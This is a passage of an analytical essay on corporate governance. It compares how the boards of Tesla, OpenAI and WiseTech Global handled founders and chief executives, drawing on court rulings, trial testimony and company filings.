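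Richard Tornetta, who owned nine shares, brought a derivative suit alleging that Musk had used his control of Tesla to make the board approve excessive pay. Control mattered because Delaware courts usually defer to a board on pay, but can require proof that a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder was "entirely fair" in both process and price.

In January 2024 Kathaleen McCormick, the head of the Court of Chancery, ruled for Tornetta and cancelled the whole award. She held that Musk was a controlling shareholder and had not proved the award fair (O'Connell, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Tesla Compensation Package*). She found that he had control because of his stake, his dominance of the company's management and his ties to the directors who were supposed to bargain with him. Some members of the compensation committee had long personal and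 business relationships with Musk, and the company's top lawyer, who handled much of the process, had been his personal lawyer. The shareholders' approval did not save the award because Tesla had told them that those committee members were independent.

In June 2024, after the findings about its directors had become public, Tesla asked its shareholders to approve the same award again, and they did. This answered the complaint that shareholders had not known about the directors' ties when they first voted. But McCormick ruled in December that a vote held after the trial could not overturn her judgment.

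Delaware's Supreme Court restored the award on 19 December 2025. The justices had "varying views on liability", according to Mondaq's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*, and ruled that cancellation was the wrong remedy, a narrower ground than rejecting the finding of control or accepting the second vote. Cancelling a contract is appropriate only if the court can put everyone back where they started, and it could not undo Musk's six years of work or the gains shareholders had made from it. Tornetta won $1 in damages, and his lawyers' fee fell from $345 million to about $54.5 million, according to Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*.

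The justices neither endorsed nor rejected McCormick's findings on control and the directors' independence. Her findings remain the most thorough examination of Tesla's board by anyone able to question its members under oath, but they concern a negotiation in 2017 and 2018, and some of those directors have since left. Even if Tornetta had won completely, Musk would have lost his options but remained chief executive.

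### Texas, and Delaware's response

McCormick's first ruling prompted Tesla to leave Delaware, according to the Cape Gazette's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Chancery Court’s Tesla decision* (2025). In June 2024, shareholders approved a move to Texas and voted for the pay award again. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 29, lets a listed company require shareholders to own up to 3% of its stock before they can bring a derivative suit, and Tesla adopted the maximum. EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026), an article about a possible merger, puts half of Tesla's shares at about 1.98 billion, so 3% of the total is roughly 119 million. Tornetta owned nine shares when he brought his case, and a shareholder would now need that 3% to bring a similar one.

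Delaware changed its corporate law in March 2025. Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the changes in court for the state, describes concern that companies would leave and stop paying franchise fees. Under the amendments, known as SB 21, courts cannot undo a deal with a controlling shareholder, or award damages against the people involved, if the deal meets certain conditions. For most deals, approval by an informed committee of disinterested directors or by disinterested shareholders is enough. Courts must also presume that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board has found that the director is independent under stock exchange rules. As Strand pointed out, those rules do not exclude the chief executive's friends from counting as independent.

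The new definition of a controlling shareholder would have mattered even more in Tornetta's case, because Musk's 22% was below the new minimum of a third of the votes. McCormick could not have treated him as a controller on the same facts. SB 21 also restricts shareholders' demands for internal company records, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds the Validity of Senate Bill 21* (2026). Shareholders use those records to find the detailed evidence they need before a court will let a derivative suit proceed.

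Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder in the power company Clearway Energy, sued over a $117 million purchase from Clearway's controlling shareholder and then challenged SB 21. He argued that the legislature had unlawfully limited the Court of Chancery's powers and eliminated existing claims. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026. The law therefore covers past transactions, except those already in litigation by 17 February 2025, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*.

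Both states have made it harder for shareholders to find out in court why a board did not dismiss its chief executive, and the restrictions on Tesla's shareholders are the stricter of the two. Neither state has weakened the board's power to dismiss a chief executive.

### The award of 2025

With the 2018 award still in doubt, Tesla's board approved another in September 2025, worth up to $1 trillion in stock. Musk would earn all of it only by meeting a series of targets over ten years, including deploying a million humanlike robots. *Control of Tesla Is at Stake in Vote* (Ewing, 2025) reports that he would then control nearly 29% of the votes. By Zytnick's measure, the largest shareholder usually decides the outcome of a vote when holding a stake of about that size.

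In a letter that Tesla (2025) filed with the SEC, Denholm told shareholders that the "fundamental question" in the vote was whether they wanted to retain Musk as chief executive and motivate him to make Tesla the world's most valuable company. She said that she and Wilson-Thompson had spent seven months on a pay plan that tied his interests to shareholders'. She warned that without the plan Tesla risked losing his "time, talent, and vision", as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla warns Elon Musk could step down if shareholders reject pay plan*.

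The two leading firms that advise funds on how to vote both opposed the award. One of them, Glass Lewis (2025), called it "excessively dilutive", meaning that the new shares would shrink other shareholders' stakes too much. In a letter on the website of SHARE (2025), a Canadian shareholder organisation, a group of investors argued that most of the directors had "close ties to the CEO" and that the board's "relentless pursuit" of keeping him had damaged Tesla's reputation and driven up executive pay.

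Shareholders approved the award on 6 November with more than 75% of the votes cast, according to Meridian Compensation Partners' *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award*. An analysis by Andrew Droste, excerpted in *Tesla’s Shareholders Want Elon to Get Paid* (2025), found that the pay proposals would have passed without the votes of insiders, including Musk. Support in the separate advisory vote on executive pay, for example, would have fallen from 78.2% to 69.2%.

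### A loyal board or a captive one

These votes are the best evidence that Tesla's directors have done what their shareholders wanted. Directors who dismissed Musk against those wishes would have had to explain whose interests they were serving. Investors backed his pay in 2018, 2024 and 2025, and the 14% fall in the share price in September 2018 showed how much value many of them thought Tesla would lose if he left. In December 2026 they re-elected Musk and Denholm for three years and approved his 2025 pay in an advisory vote, according to *特斯拉股东批准2025年高管薪酬咨询性议案* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

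But the board had framed the vote as a choice between approving the award and risking Musk's departure, and it did not name a possible successor for shareholders to compare him with. A shareholder who thought Musk overpaid, or unfit, might still have voted yes for fear that the shares would fall the next morning. Approval of his pay is also weak evidence of how the directors would handle an allegation of misconduct, which they might have to judge before shareholders knew about it.

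The board's membership gives some grounds for doubt. Its nine directors include Musk and his brother Kimbal. Ira Ehrenpreis, who chairs the committees on pay and governance, joined the board of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger*). The directors also serve staggered terms. In 2025 the board proposed dropping the rules that require more than a simple majority for some decisions. Holders of 39.4% of all shares voted in favour, more than half of the shares voted but too few to change the rules. The board did not try again in 2026.

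Future votes may be weaker evidence of what shareholders want, because small shareholders can join a voluntary programme that automatically votes their shares as the board recommends. The SEC cleared the programme in September 2026, according to *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board* (Lambert, 2026). It did not apply to that December's meeting.

Directors can be too close to Musk to judge him and still give shareholders what they want, as long as his interests match the shareholders'. The proposed merger with SpaceX is a harder test because a price that is good for one company's shareholders may be bad for the other's. Denholm leads the special committee negotiating for Tesla. On 3 December 2026 she told shareholders that there was no agreement yet, and any deal would need the support of the holders of more than half of all Tesla's shares.

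## OpenAI in 2023: a removal reversed in five days

Four of the six directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wanted to remove their chief executive, co-founder Sam Altman, whereas Tesla's directors wanted to keep theirs. The four faced almost no formal constraints, and they announced Altman's dismissal on 17 November 2023. By 22 November he was chief executive again, and three of the four had lost their board seats.

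Much of what the public knows about those days comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused Altman and others of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose. At least five of the six directors testified under oath, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in April and May 2026.

### A board with no shareholders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it restructured to raise money through a for-profit company in which investors and employees took stakes. But the nonprofit remained "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" (OpenAI, 2023), and its board could dismiss the chief executive.

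A nonprofit has no owners, so nobody could reverse the board's decision by voting the directors out. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, according to Fortune (2024), but had no board seat. During the crisis, Fortune (2023) quoted OpenAI's charter, which states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and reported that none of the six directors had a financial stake in the company. That last claim was too broad, because OpenAI had made it only about its independent directors, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and a director, later testified that he owned equity.

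The bylaws, in force since January 2016, let a majority of the directors remove any director by written consent, without warning or a meeting. A chief executive with a seat on an ordinary Delaware board can veto written consents, but Altman could not. The board had six directors, so four signatures were enough to remove him as a director.

| Director | Position before the removal | Part in the removal | Afterwards |
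|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | chief executive | dismissed, and removed from the board | chief executive again; back on the board in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | president and board chair | removed from the board | president again, without a seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | chief scientist | signed | lost his seat; left OpenAI in 2024 |
| Adam D'Angelo | independent; chief executive of the website Quora | signed | stayed on the board |
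| Helen Toner | independent; policy researcher at Georgetown University | signed | left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | independent; technology entrepreneur | signed | left the board |

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of lawyers questioning him on 1 October 2025, he objected to the word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible. He was waiting for a time when "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". That time came after three directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, left during 2023. If they had stayed, the four directors who voted to remove Altman would have been a minority on a board of nine.

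The new majority was fragile. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its competitor Anthropic. He testified that he thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed with Altman whether to ask her to leave, and supported doing so at least at one point. Without Toner, the other three would still have had three of five votes, but one new director on Altman's side would have produced a tie. The four therefore had a reason to act quickly, although Sutskever attributed their haste to inexperience.

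### From Friday to Wednesday

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document ending Altman's employment and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They told Altman on a video call at about noon the next day. Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that Altman testified he had called it "a terrible way to execute it" and the directors had replied that it was too late to stop.

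In a brief public statement, the board said that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work. It gave no example. It also announced that Brockman would give up the chair but keep his job, reporting to the new chief executive. Brockman testified that he learned this in an eight-minute call and was given no reason, according to The Verge's *The blip* (2026). He resigned within hours, as did the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, and two other researchers. They began planning a new company with Altman.

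By Saturday, Microsoft and other investors were pressing for Altman's return. The directors discussed it with him and agreed in principle to resign, but let the deadline pass. That weekend they also considered handing OpenAI's leadership to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. Sutskever recalled a call in which Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, were excited about a merger but raised practical obstacles. He said the talks went on only "extremely briefly". Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner testified that she thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Field and Lopatto (2026), who were also covering the trial for The Verge.

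It is unclear whether OpenAI's board or Anthropic made the first approach. Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had initiated contact, though he described the merger as Anthropic's proposal. The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger*, which relays a November 2023 report by The Information, says the board approached Dario Amodei about becoming chief executive and he declined. The directors then approached Nat Friedman, who had run the software site GitHub, and Alex Wang of the data company Scale AI, and both reportedly declined. The board was still looking for a chief executive after the announcement, which suggests it had not planned the succession.

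On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The board decided against reinstating Altman and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shear was the company's third chief executive in three days. The directors issued another statement, saying that Altman's behaviour and "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but again gave no examples.

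Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between that evening and Monday morning, according to Field's account of the trial exhibits. Altman asked how the talks were going, and Murati replied that they were "directionally very bad". He offered to "just walk away if that helps". She told him the directors had explained to her at length why he could not be chief executive, and that they "don't care if everyone quits".

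On Monday 20 November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. He was willing to hire everyone at OpenAI. The same day, OpenAI employees wrote to the board threatening to join them unless the directors resigned. By one count, 745 of the 770 employees signed the letter, about 97%. Field puts the eventual number at more than 750. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologised for his part in the removal.

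Many employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The turmoil put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned.

The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday 21 November. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair of a new board with D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an independent review of the events. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, he wrote that the company "didn't lose a single employee" or a single customer. Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Microsoft had suggested 14 possible directors, but OpenAI only ever appointed one of them, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former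 head of the Gates Foundation, who joined in March 2024.

### What the directors held against Altman

In a podcast in May 2024, Toner became the first director to explain Altman's removal in detail. She said that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She also said that Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

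Her testimony in 2026 was similar. She said the dismissal resulted from a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty, not from any single act (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). She was not surprised to learn about ChatGPT from screenshots, because she was used to the board not being well informed. She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee him. Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, testified that the whole board had been extremely concerned at getting no notice.

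According to Field and Lopatto's account of the evidence, Altman told Sutskever that another director thought Toner should resign over her article, but that director denied having said so. If the evidence is right, Altman misrepresented one director to another to change the membership of the board that supervised him. A board could reasonably take that more seriously than late notice about a product.

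McCauley's reasons were more general. She said the nonprofit structure could work only if management kept the board informed, and that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She described "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour, complaints from senior executives, and a culture in which others at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty.

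Murati was not a director, but she supplied much of the directors' evidence. Her main example involved the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed new models before release. She testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need this review. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined as the company's top lawyer, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review. Asked whether Altman had been truthful with her by autumn 2023, she paused for a long time and answered "not always", according to Futurism's *Under Oath* (2026).

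But Murati also described her criticism as "completely management related". In a September 2022 document that she apparently shared with Altman, she complained of "constant panic" about projects and people, and asked him to raise concerns with her directly instead of letting her hear them from others. She testified that he undermined her and set executives against one another, and that the problems continued after his return. These are ordinary reasons for a board to replace a chief executive, but they fall well short of what employment contracts usually count as cause.

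### The 52-page memo

After Sutskever talked with the three independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever compiled the complaints into a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He testified that he thought the right response was "termination". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

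Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in an email that disappeared after delivery. He worried about leaks and thought that if Altman found out about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Anyone who complains to the board about a chief executive has some reason to fear this. But the secrecy also kept the memo from anyone who might have corrected a mistake in it. Sutskever thought he had probably shown it to Murati, but to nobody else at the company.

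Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, went through the memo with Sutskever page by page, asking where each claim came from. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. One passage, about why Altman had left an earlier job, rested on Murati's account of what Brad Lightcap, another executive, had told her. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, and he didn't check a similar claim about Brockman's career with Brockman. When Eddy asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

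The memo also covered the dispute over the safety review of a model called GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. At his deposition he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed it. He said he had thought he knew at the time, but only from second-hand accounts, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He denied having learned any facts that changed his view, and described second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

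The memo suggested that the directors talk to several people, including the senior researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had done so, and he never discussed it with the other directors. Toner acknowledged that the board had not let Altman or Brockman give their side and had not looked at their personnel files.

Murati's testimony has since filled part of this gap. She heard directly from both Altman and Kwon about the safety review, so that allegation no longer depends on Sutskever's retelling. Her account is also narrower than that of Musk's lawyers, who contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. If that was the model Murati described, it went through the review because she insisted on it, and her remaining allegation is that Altman misreported a lawyer's advice.

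All of these witnesses had interests. Murati and Sutskever now run companies that compete with OpenAI. But according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, Sutskever also has an OpenAI stake worth about $7 billion, so he would lose a great deal if his testimony damaged the company. He thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Murati had publicly supported Altman's return in 2023, which makes her criticism harder to dismiss as an old grudge but also raises the question of why she did not voice it when the directors needed her to.

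### Altman's reply and the WilmerHale review

Altman told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy business person". He said there had been "misunderstandings" with the directors and added, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He was not aware of some of the specific accusations and criticised how the board had handled his removal.

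OpenAI says an independent review examined the matter fully. On 8 December 2023, two and a half weeks after the deal to reinstate Altman, a special committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its mandate covered the events surrounding the removals, including the management and governance complaints the old board had received and any other complaints the firm found. WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, their advisers and OpenAI executives.

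OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman had led to his dismissal, and that the public statement of 17 November accurately described the board's decision and reasons. It found that the directors had not dismissed him because they were worried about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. It also found that the board had acted "within its broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the board had acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

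The final phrase was good for Altman, but few boards ever have to decide whether a chief executive's conduct leaves them no choice but to remove him. Directors can dismiss a chief executive because they no longer trust him, and WilmerHale found that this was what had happened. The summary doesn't state whether Altman had in fact been less than candid, or whether the directors had good reason to distrust him.

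The finding about product safety can be reconciled with the testimony of Toner and Murati. Both described Altman misinforming colleagues about safety procedures, but neither claimed that a particular product was dangerous. The directors saw this as a matter of trust, even though it concerned safety.

OpenAI did not publish WilmerHale's report (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders cannot compare the summary with the evidence behind it. Zilis testified that the firm had not shared what really happened with the public, and that this concerned her more than anything else about the episode. She was a witness for Musk, and his lawyers represented her. Sutskever, whom the reviewers had interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent but was too far removed from the review to judge its integrity.

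Taylor and Summers had no part in the events under review, but they had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. A finding that the dismissal was justified would have called that deal into question. This problem was hard to avoid because the previous directors had dismissed Altman, agreed to his return, and left the investigation to their successors. At Uber, by contrast, the lawyers investigated before the board decided what to do about Travis Kalanick.

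After the review, the board expressed "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman, and Altman regained his board seat. Three new directors joined: Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, a former top lawyer at Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at the company until the end of 2024, testified that she worried the replacements lacked the safety experience of the directors who had left.

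### What the trial did not decide

According to RTÉ, Musk asked for about $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, to be paid to the OpenAI nonprofit, and for the removal of Altman and Brockman. On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued after the statute of limitations expired. It therefore did not decide whether the board was right to dismiss Altman or whether he had misled anyone.

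David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, gave expert testimony at the trial on the board's duties. He said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important tasks, and that the board may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. He added that a board could not accept a chief executive who failed to give it complete and reliable information. But he was answering hypothetical questions in which Musk's lawyers supplied the facts, and the jury never had to decide whether those facts were true.

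The testimony is still valuable because the witnesses gave it under oath and opposing lawyers challenged parts of it. But the lawyers chose their questions to win a case about OpenAI's charitable purpose, and some material relevant to the removal is not public. For instance, the lawyers were still arguing about Sutskever's memo on Brockman when Sutskever's deposition ended.

### Why the board gave way

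The removal may have failed because the evidence against Altman was too weak, because the directors carried it out badly, or because the employees and Microsoft had the power to undo any removal they disliked. All three explanations could be true, but the testimony supports some more strongly than others.

The weakness of the evidence explains less of the reversal than the other factors do. The memo had the faults that Eddy exposed, and a careful investigation would have fixed many of them. But neither Nadella nor the employees who signed the letter had read the memo, and they could not have judged the evidence weak without seeing any. The central complaint has also held up fairly well. Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati all repeated it under oath, though Altman denies any intent to deceive and no court has ruled on it. The lack of an investigation probably mattered indirectly, because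 directors who had checked their claims and heard Altman's answers would have found it easier to explain themselves in public.

The view that the board executed the removal poorly has much more support, including from people who wanted Altman gone. Sutskever called the process "rushed", blamed the board's inexperience and said he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". WilmerHale found that the old board had not foreseen that its actions would destabilise the company. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner told the Wall Street Journal a few weeks later that the aim had been "to strengthen OpenAI".

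The directors' worst mistake was probably to rely on Murati without securing her public support. She had supplied their evidence and they had made her chief executive, so she was best placed to tell the staff that the complaints were real. According to Toner, Murati told the board that she did not want to stay as interim chief executive unless it could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati could have done that herself, and testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew, without realising "that she was the wind". Murati said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". By Monday morning she was texting Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were "close to having the board resign".

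According to Lopatto, Nadella testified that nobody gave him details of why Altman had been fired, and that the board looked to him like "sort of amateur city". He therefore had no information to weigh against his existing relationship with Altman. Microsoft's interests might have led him to support Altman even after a full explanation, but by giving him none, the directors lost any chance of keeping him neutral.

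A slower, more open removal would also have been risky. Sutskever kept the discussions from Altman because he expected Altman to stop them, and Altman had already raised the possibility of Toner's departure. But the directors could have prepared their explanation and chosen a willing successor without telling Altman, and still kept most of the surprise they wanted.

The employees' power to leave best explains why the board gave in when it did. The directors held out through the weekend against investors, executives and Altman, and even appointed a new chief executive. They agreed to go the day after Microsoft's offer and the staff letter. The letter's threat was unusually credible. Employees who want to resign over a dismissal normally have to find new jobs separately, and most decide to stay. Here, Microsoft was ready to hire all of them, under the managers they wanted, with the computing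 power their work required, which it was already supplying to OpenAI.

Nadella described Microsoft's position during the crisis as "below them, above them, around them". He testified that he meant the computing power underneath OpenAI's models, the products built on top of them and the software connections around them. He said he was trying to reassure people who feared everything would "crumble" if OpenAI disappeared. He also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a competitor. Zilis heard the words as a claim to complete control and called them "terrifying". On either reading, the board oversaw a company that depended on Microsoft far more than Microsoft depended on it.

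The number of signatures probably overstates how strongly employees supported Altman. Once most colleagues had signed, refusing took more courage than signing, and Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation for not supporting him. Some wanted to protect the share sale. Others may have objected mainly to the way the board had acted, which the letter criticised. Nobody knows how many would have gone to Microsoft, and the directors had to decide without knowing. Losing even a third of the researchers would have badly damaged OpenAI.

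Fewer employees might have signed the letter if the board had handled the removal better. If Murati had defended the decision and the directors had given two or three concrete examples, some employees would have hesitated, and Microsoft would have had less reason to make its offer so quickly. But Brockman and three senior researchers resigned on the first day, before anyone could have known how the board would explain itself, and the share sale would have been in doubt however well the directors behaved. A competent removal would have been more likely to succeed, though probably not certain to.

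According to Sutskever, when executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. An ordinary company's directors would find that answer hard to defend, but OpenAI's directors owed their duty to a mission and could in principle have accepted the company's collapse if they thought the company was dangerous. Sutskever could imagine "extreme circumstances" in which he would agree with Toner, but said that these were not the circumstances of November 2023. The argument was also weak in practice, because if most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have carried on the same research there, outside the authority of the nonprofit's directors.

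## WiseTech: the founder stays and the directors leave

No shareholder could overrule OpenAI's directors, but the directors of WiseTech Global, one of Australia's largest technology companies, had to judge Richard White, who owned more than a third of its shares. WiseTech makes CargoWise, software that freight companies use to manage shipments and customs paperwork. White founded the company with Maree Isaacs in 1994 and ran it for 30 years. He stepped down as chief executive in October 2024 after allegations about his private and professional conduct, but four months later he was chairing the board.

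### From chief executive to consultant

*Scandal-plagued billionaire White retakes control of WiseTech* (Whitley, 2025) lists the main allegations, including claims that White paid a former partner millions of dollars to settle allegations of inappropriate behaviour, had a relationship with an employee and bullied a board member. DealStreetAsia's *Pension fund AustralianSuper exits WiseTech Global over leadership transition* reports that the parties settled a lawsuit over the allegations two days before White announced his departure.

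On 24 October White stepped down as chief executive and director, at his own request according to WiseTech Global's *Key Business Update* (2024). The finance chief, Andrew Cartledge, became interim chief executive. White was to become a full-time consultant for ten years, on A$1 million a year, with the title "Founder and Founding CEO". Either side could end the arrangement on two years' notice, or sooner for misconduct or a material breach. The board had taken away his position but wanted to keep him working on products. *Richard White is sorry, but he is still the key man* (2024), the Australian Shareholders' Association's report on that November's annual meeting, makes the same point in its title.

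The board hired two law firms, Herbert Smith Freehills and Seyfarth Shaw, to help it review the allegations. The first findings, in WiseTech Global's *Update on Board Review* (2024), largely favoured White. Seyfarth concluded that he had disclosed his relationships as company policy required, and it found no evidence that he had misused company money. A former director, Christine Holman, had alleged bullying when she resigned. Seyfarth concluded that such behaviour was not ongoing, although some managers could find White's manner "uncomfortable and confronting".

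In February 2025 WiseTech announced that an employee and a supplier had made confidential complaints about White. WiseTech Global's *Media commentary* (2025) also disclosed that he and the board were still negotiating the details of his consultancy, more than three months after announcing it. The Australian stock exchange asked why the company had not told investors that the contract was unsigned. WiseTech replied that this was "not material", according to The Nightly.

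### Four of six resign

On 24 February the chair, Richard Dammery, and three other independent directors, Lisa Brock, Michael Malone and Fiona Pak-Poy, announced that they would leave. WiseTech Global's *WiseTech Board changes and guidance update* (2025) attributes their departure to "intractable differences" and differing views about White's role. Press text reposted on an investors' forum under the title *WTC Governance* attributes it to a dispute over releasing the review, but that is weak evidence for the cause.

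The board had six members, according to Capital Brief's *Four WiseTech Global board members resign over handling of Richard White*, so the four who resigned had the same majority as the directors who dismissed Sam Altman. They could have outvoted the other two, Isaacs and Charles Gibbon, a former chair. Instead they signed the half-year accounts and left on 26 February. Mike Gregg, who had been a WiseTech director from 2006 to 2022, joined the board that day, and White became executive chair.

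### Why a majority of the board was not enough

White had none of the high-vote shares that protect many American founders. But under Australian law, holders of 5% of the votes can make a public company call a shareholders' meeting, and a simple majority of the votes cast can remove or appoint directors. Delaware's test for removing directors is harder to meet because it requires a majority of all the votes that could be cast.

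White held about 115.3 million shares in October 2025, according to Market Index's *Richard White*. At the annual meeting a month later, shareholders cast about 268.5 million votes on one ordinary resolution, according to WiseTech Global (2025). At that turnout, White's shares carried 43% of the votes. To win a contested election, he would have needed another 19 million votes, or about one in eight of those cast by other shareholders. His opponents would have needed almost 88% of the other shareholders' votes. His stake had been slightly larger in February, when Whitley put it at 37% of the company.

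The four directors therefore controlled the board only until White chose to call a meeting. They could have used the time to finish the review, publish it and keep him off the board. He would then have had to seek other shareholders' support in public, and he would probably have got it. The directors would also have spent those months fighting the person in charge of product development at a company already late with three important products.

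### What resignation achieved and what it cost

A resigning director can tell shareholders that something is wrong without proving it, and a group resignation is hard to dismiss as one person's grievance. WiseTech's shares fell 20% to A$97.25 on the day it announced the resignations, according to Morningstar's *Turmoil at WiseTech*. The company warned in the same announcement that revenue would be at the bottom of the forecast range, which may explain some of the fall. Morningstar did not consider the loss of the directors material and left its estimate of the company's value at A$105 a share. When White returned two days later, the shares rose by as much as 8.4%, then lost most of the gain.

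The resignations also put the company in breach of ASX rules, because its audit committee no longer had three non-executive directors. That gave WiseTech a reason to recruit independent directors quickly, and it appointed two on 31 March. Smith and Newell report in *ASIC looking into WiseTech boardroom exodus as founder Richard White regains control* that the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, began preliminary enquiries.

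By resigning, the four directors gave up their votes on every later decision about White. WiseTech Global's *New Board Update* (2025) put Gregg in charge of completing the review and gave White a leading part in choosing the next chief executive. Gregg, Gibbon and Isaacs then formed the sub-committee that decided how to respond to the lawyers' findings. Isaacs was an executive as well as White's co-founder, and Gregg had spent about 16 years on the board while White ran the company. Directors who resign also lose access to company papers and generally have to keep what they have learned confidential, so the four could not easily explain their protest afterwards.

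### The findings that followed

Shareholders had wanted to see the review, and on 19 March the new board published a second set of findings that were much worse for White. According to WiseTech Global's *Update on Board Review* (2025), he had given the board incomplete information about two close personal relationships, one with an employee and one with a person connected to a supplier. Seyfarth found his statements "not fully transparent and candid", and misleading in some respects. He also had not disclosed the nature and duration of these relationships while the November findings were being prepared, so the lawyers had partly cleared him based on an incomplete account.

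White had personally negotiated the supplier's contract without disclosing his conflict of interest, and the contract did not adequately protect WiseTech. Seyfarth found no evidence that he had profited from the contract. It also found no support for the employee's complaints of pay discrimination and excessive hours, although the employee chose not to take part in the review.

White accepted the findings. He said the matters were personal but that, in hindsight, he would have disclosed them more fully and handled the contract differently. The sub-committee told him that such conduct was unacceptable and must not be repeated. It began tightening the code of conduct, and White remained executive chair.

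Unlike the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman, WiseTech's board had a law firm's written findings that White had misled it. He still kept his job, because even a careful investigation doesn't change who holds the votes. The board closed the review in December 2025. Brandon How of Capital Brief reported that the board had no information showing inappropriate company spending on two employees with whom White had had relationships.

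### Investors who sold and investors who stayed

AustralianSuper, the country's largest pension fund, had owned WiseTech shares since the company listed in 2016. In March 2025 it sold the last of them, a 1.9% stake worth about A$580 million, according to Reuters' *Pension fund AustralianSuper exits WiseTech Global as leadership transition disappoints* (2025). Its head of Australian equities, Shaun Manuell, said the fund had needed a "sensible transition plan" that balanced governance with the founder's role, as quoted in Black's *Super fund offloads $580m stake in embattled tech firm*. The sale was a public rebuke, but AustralianSuper, like the directors who resigned, could no longer vote against White.

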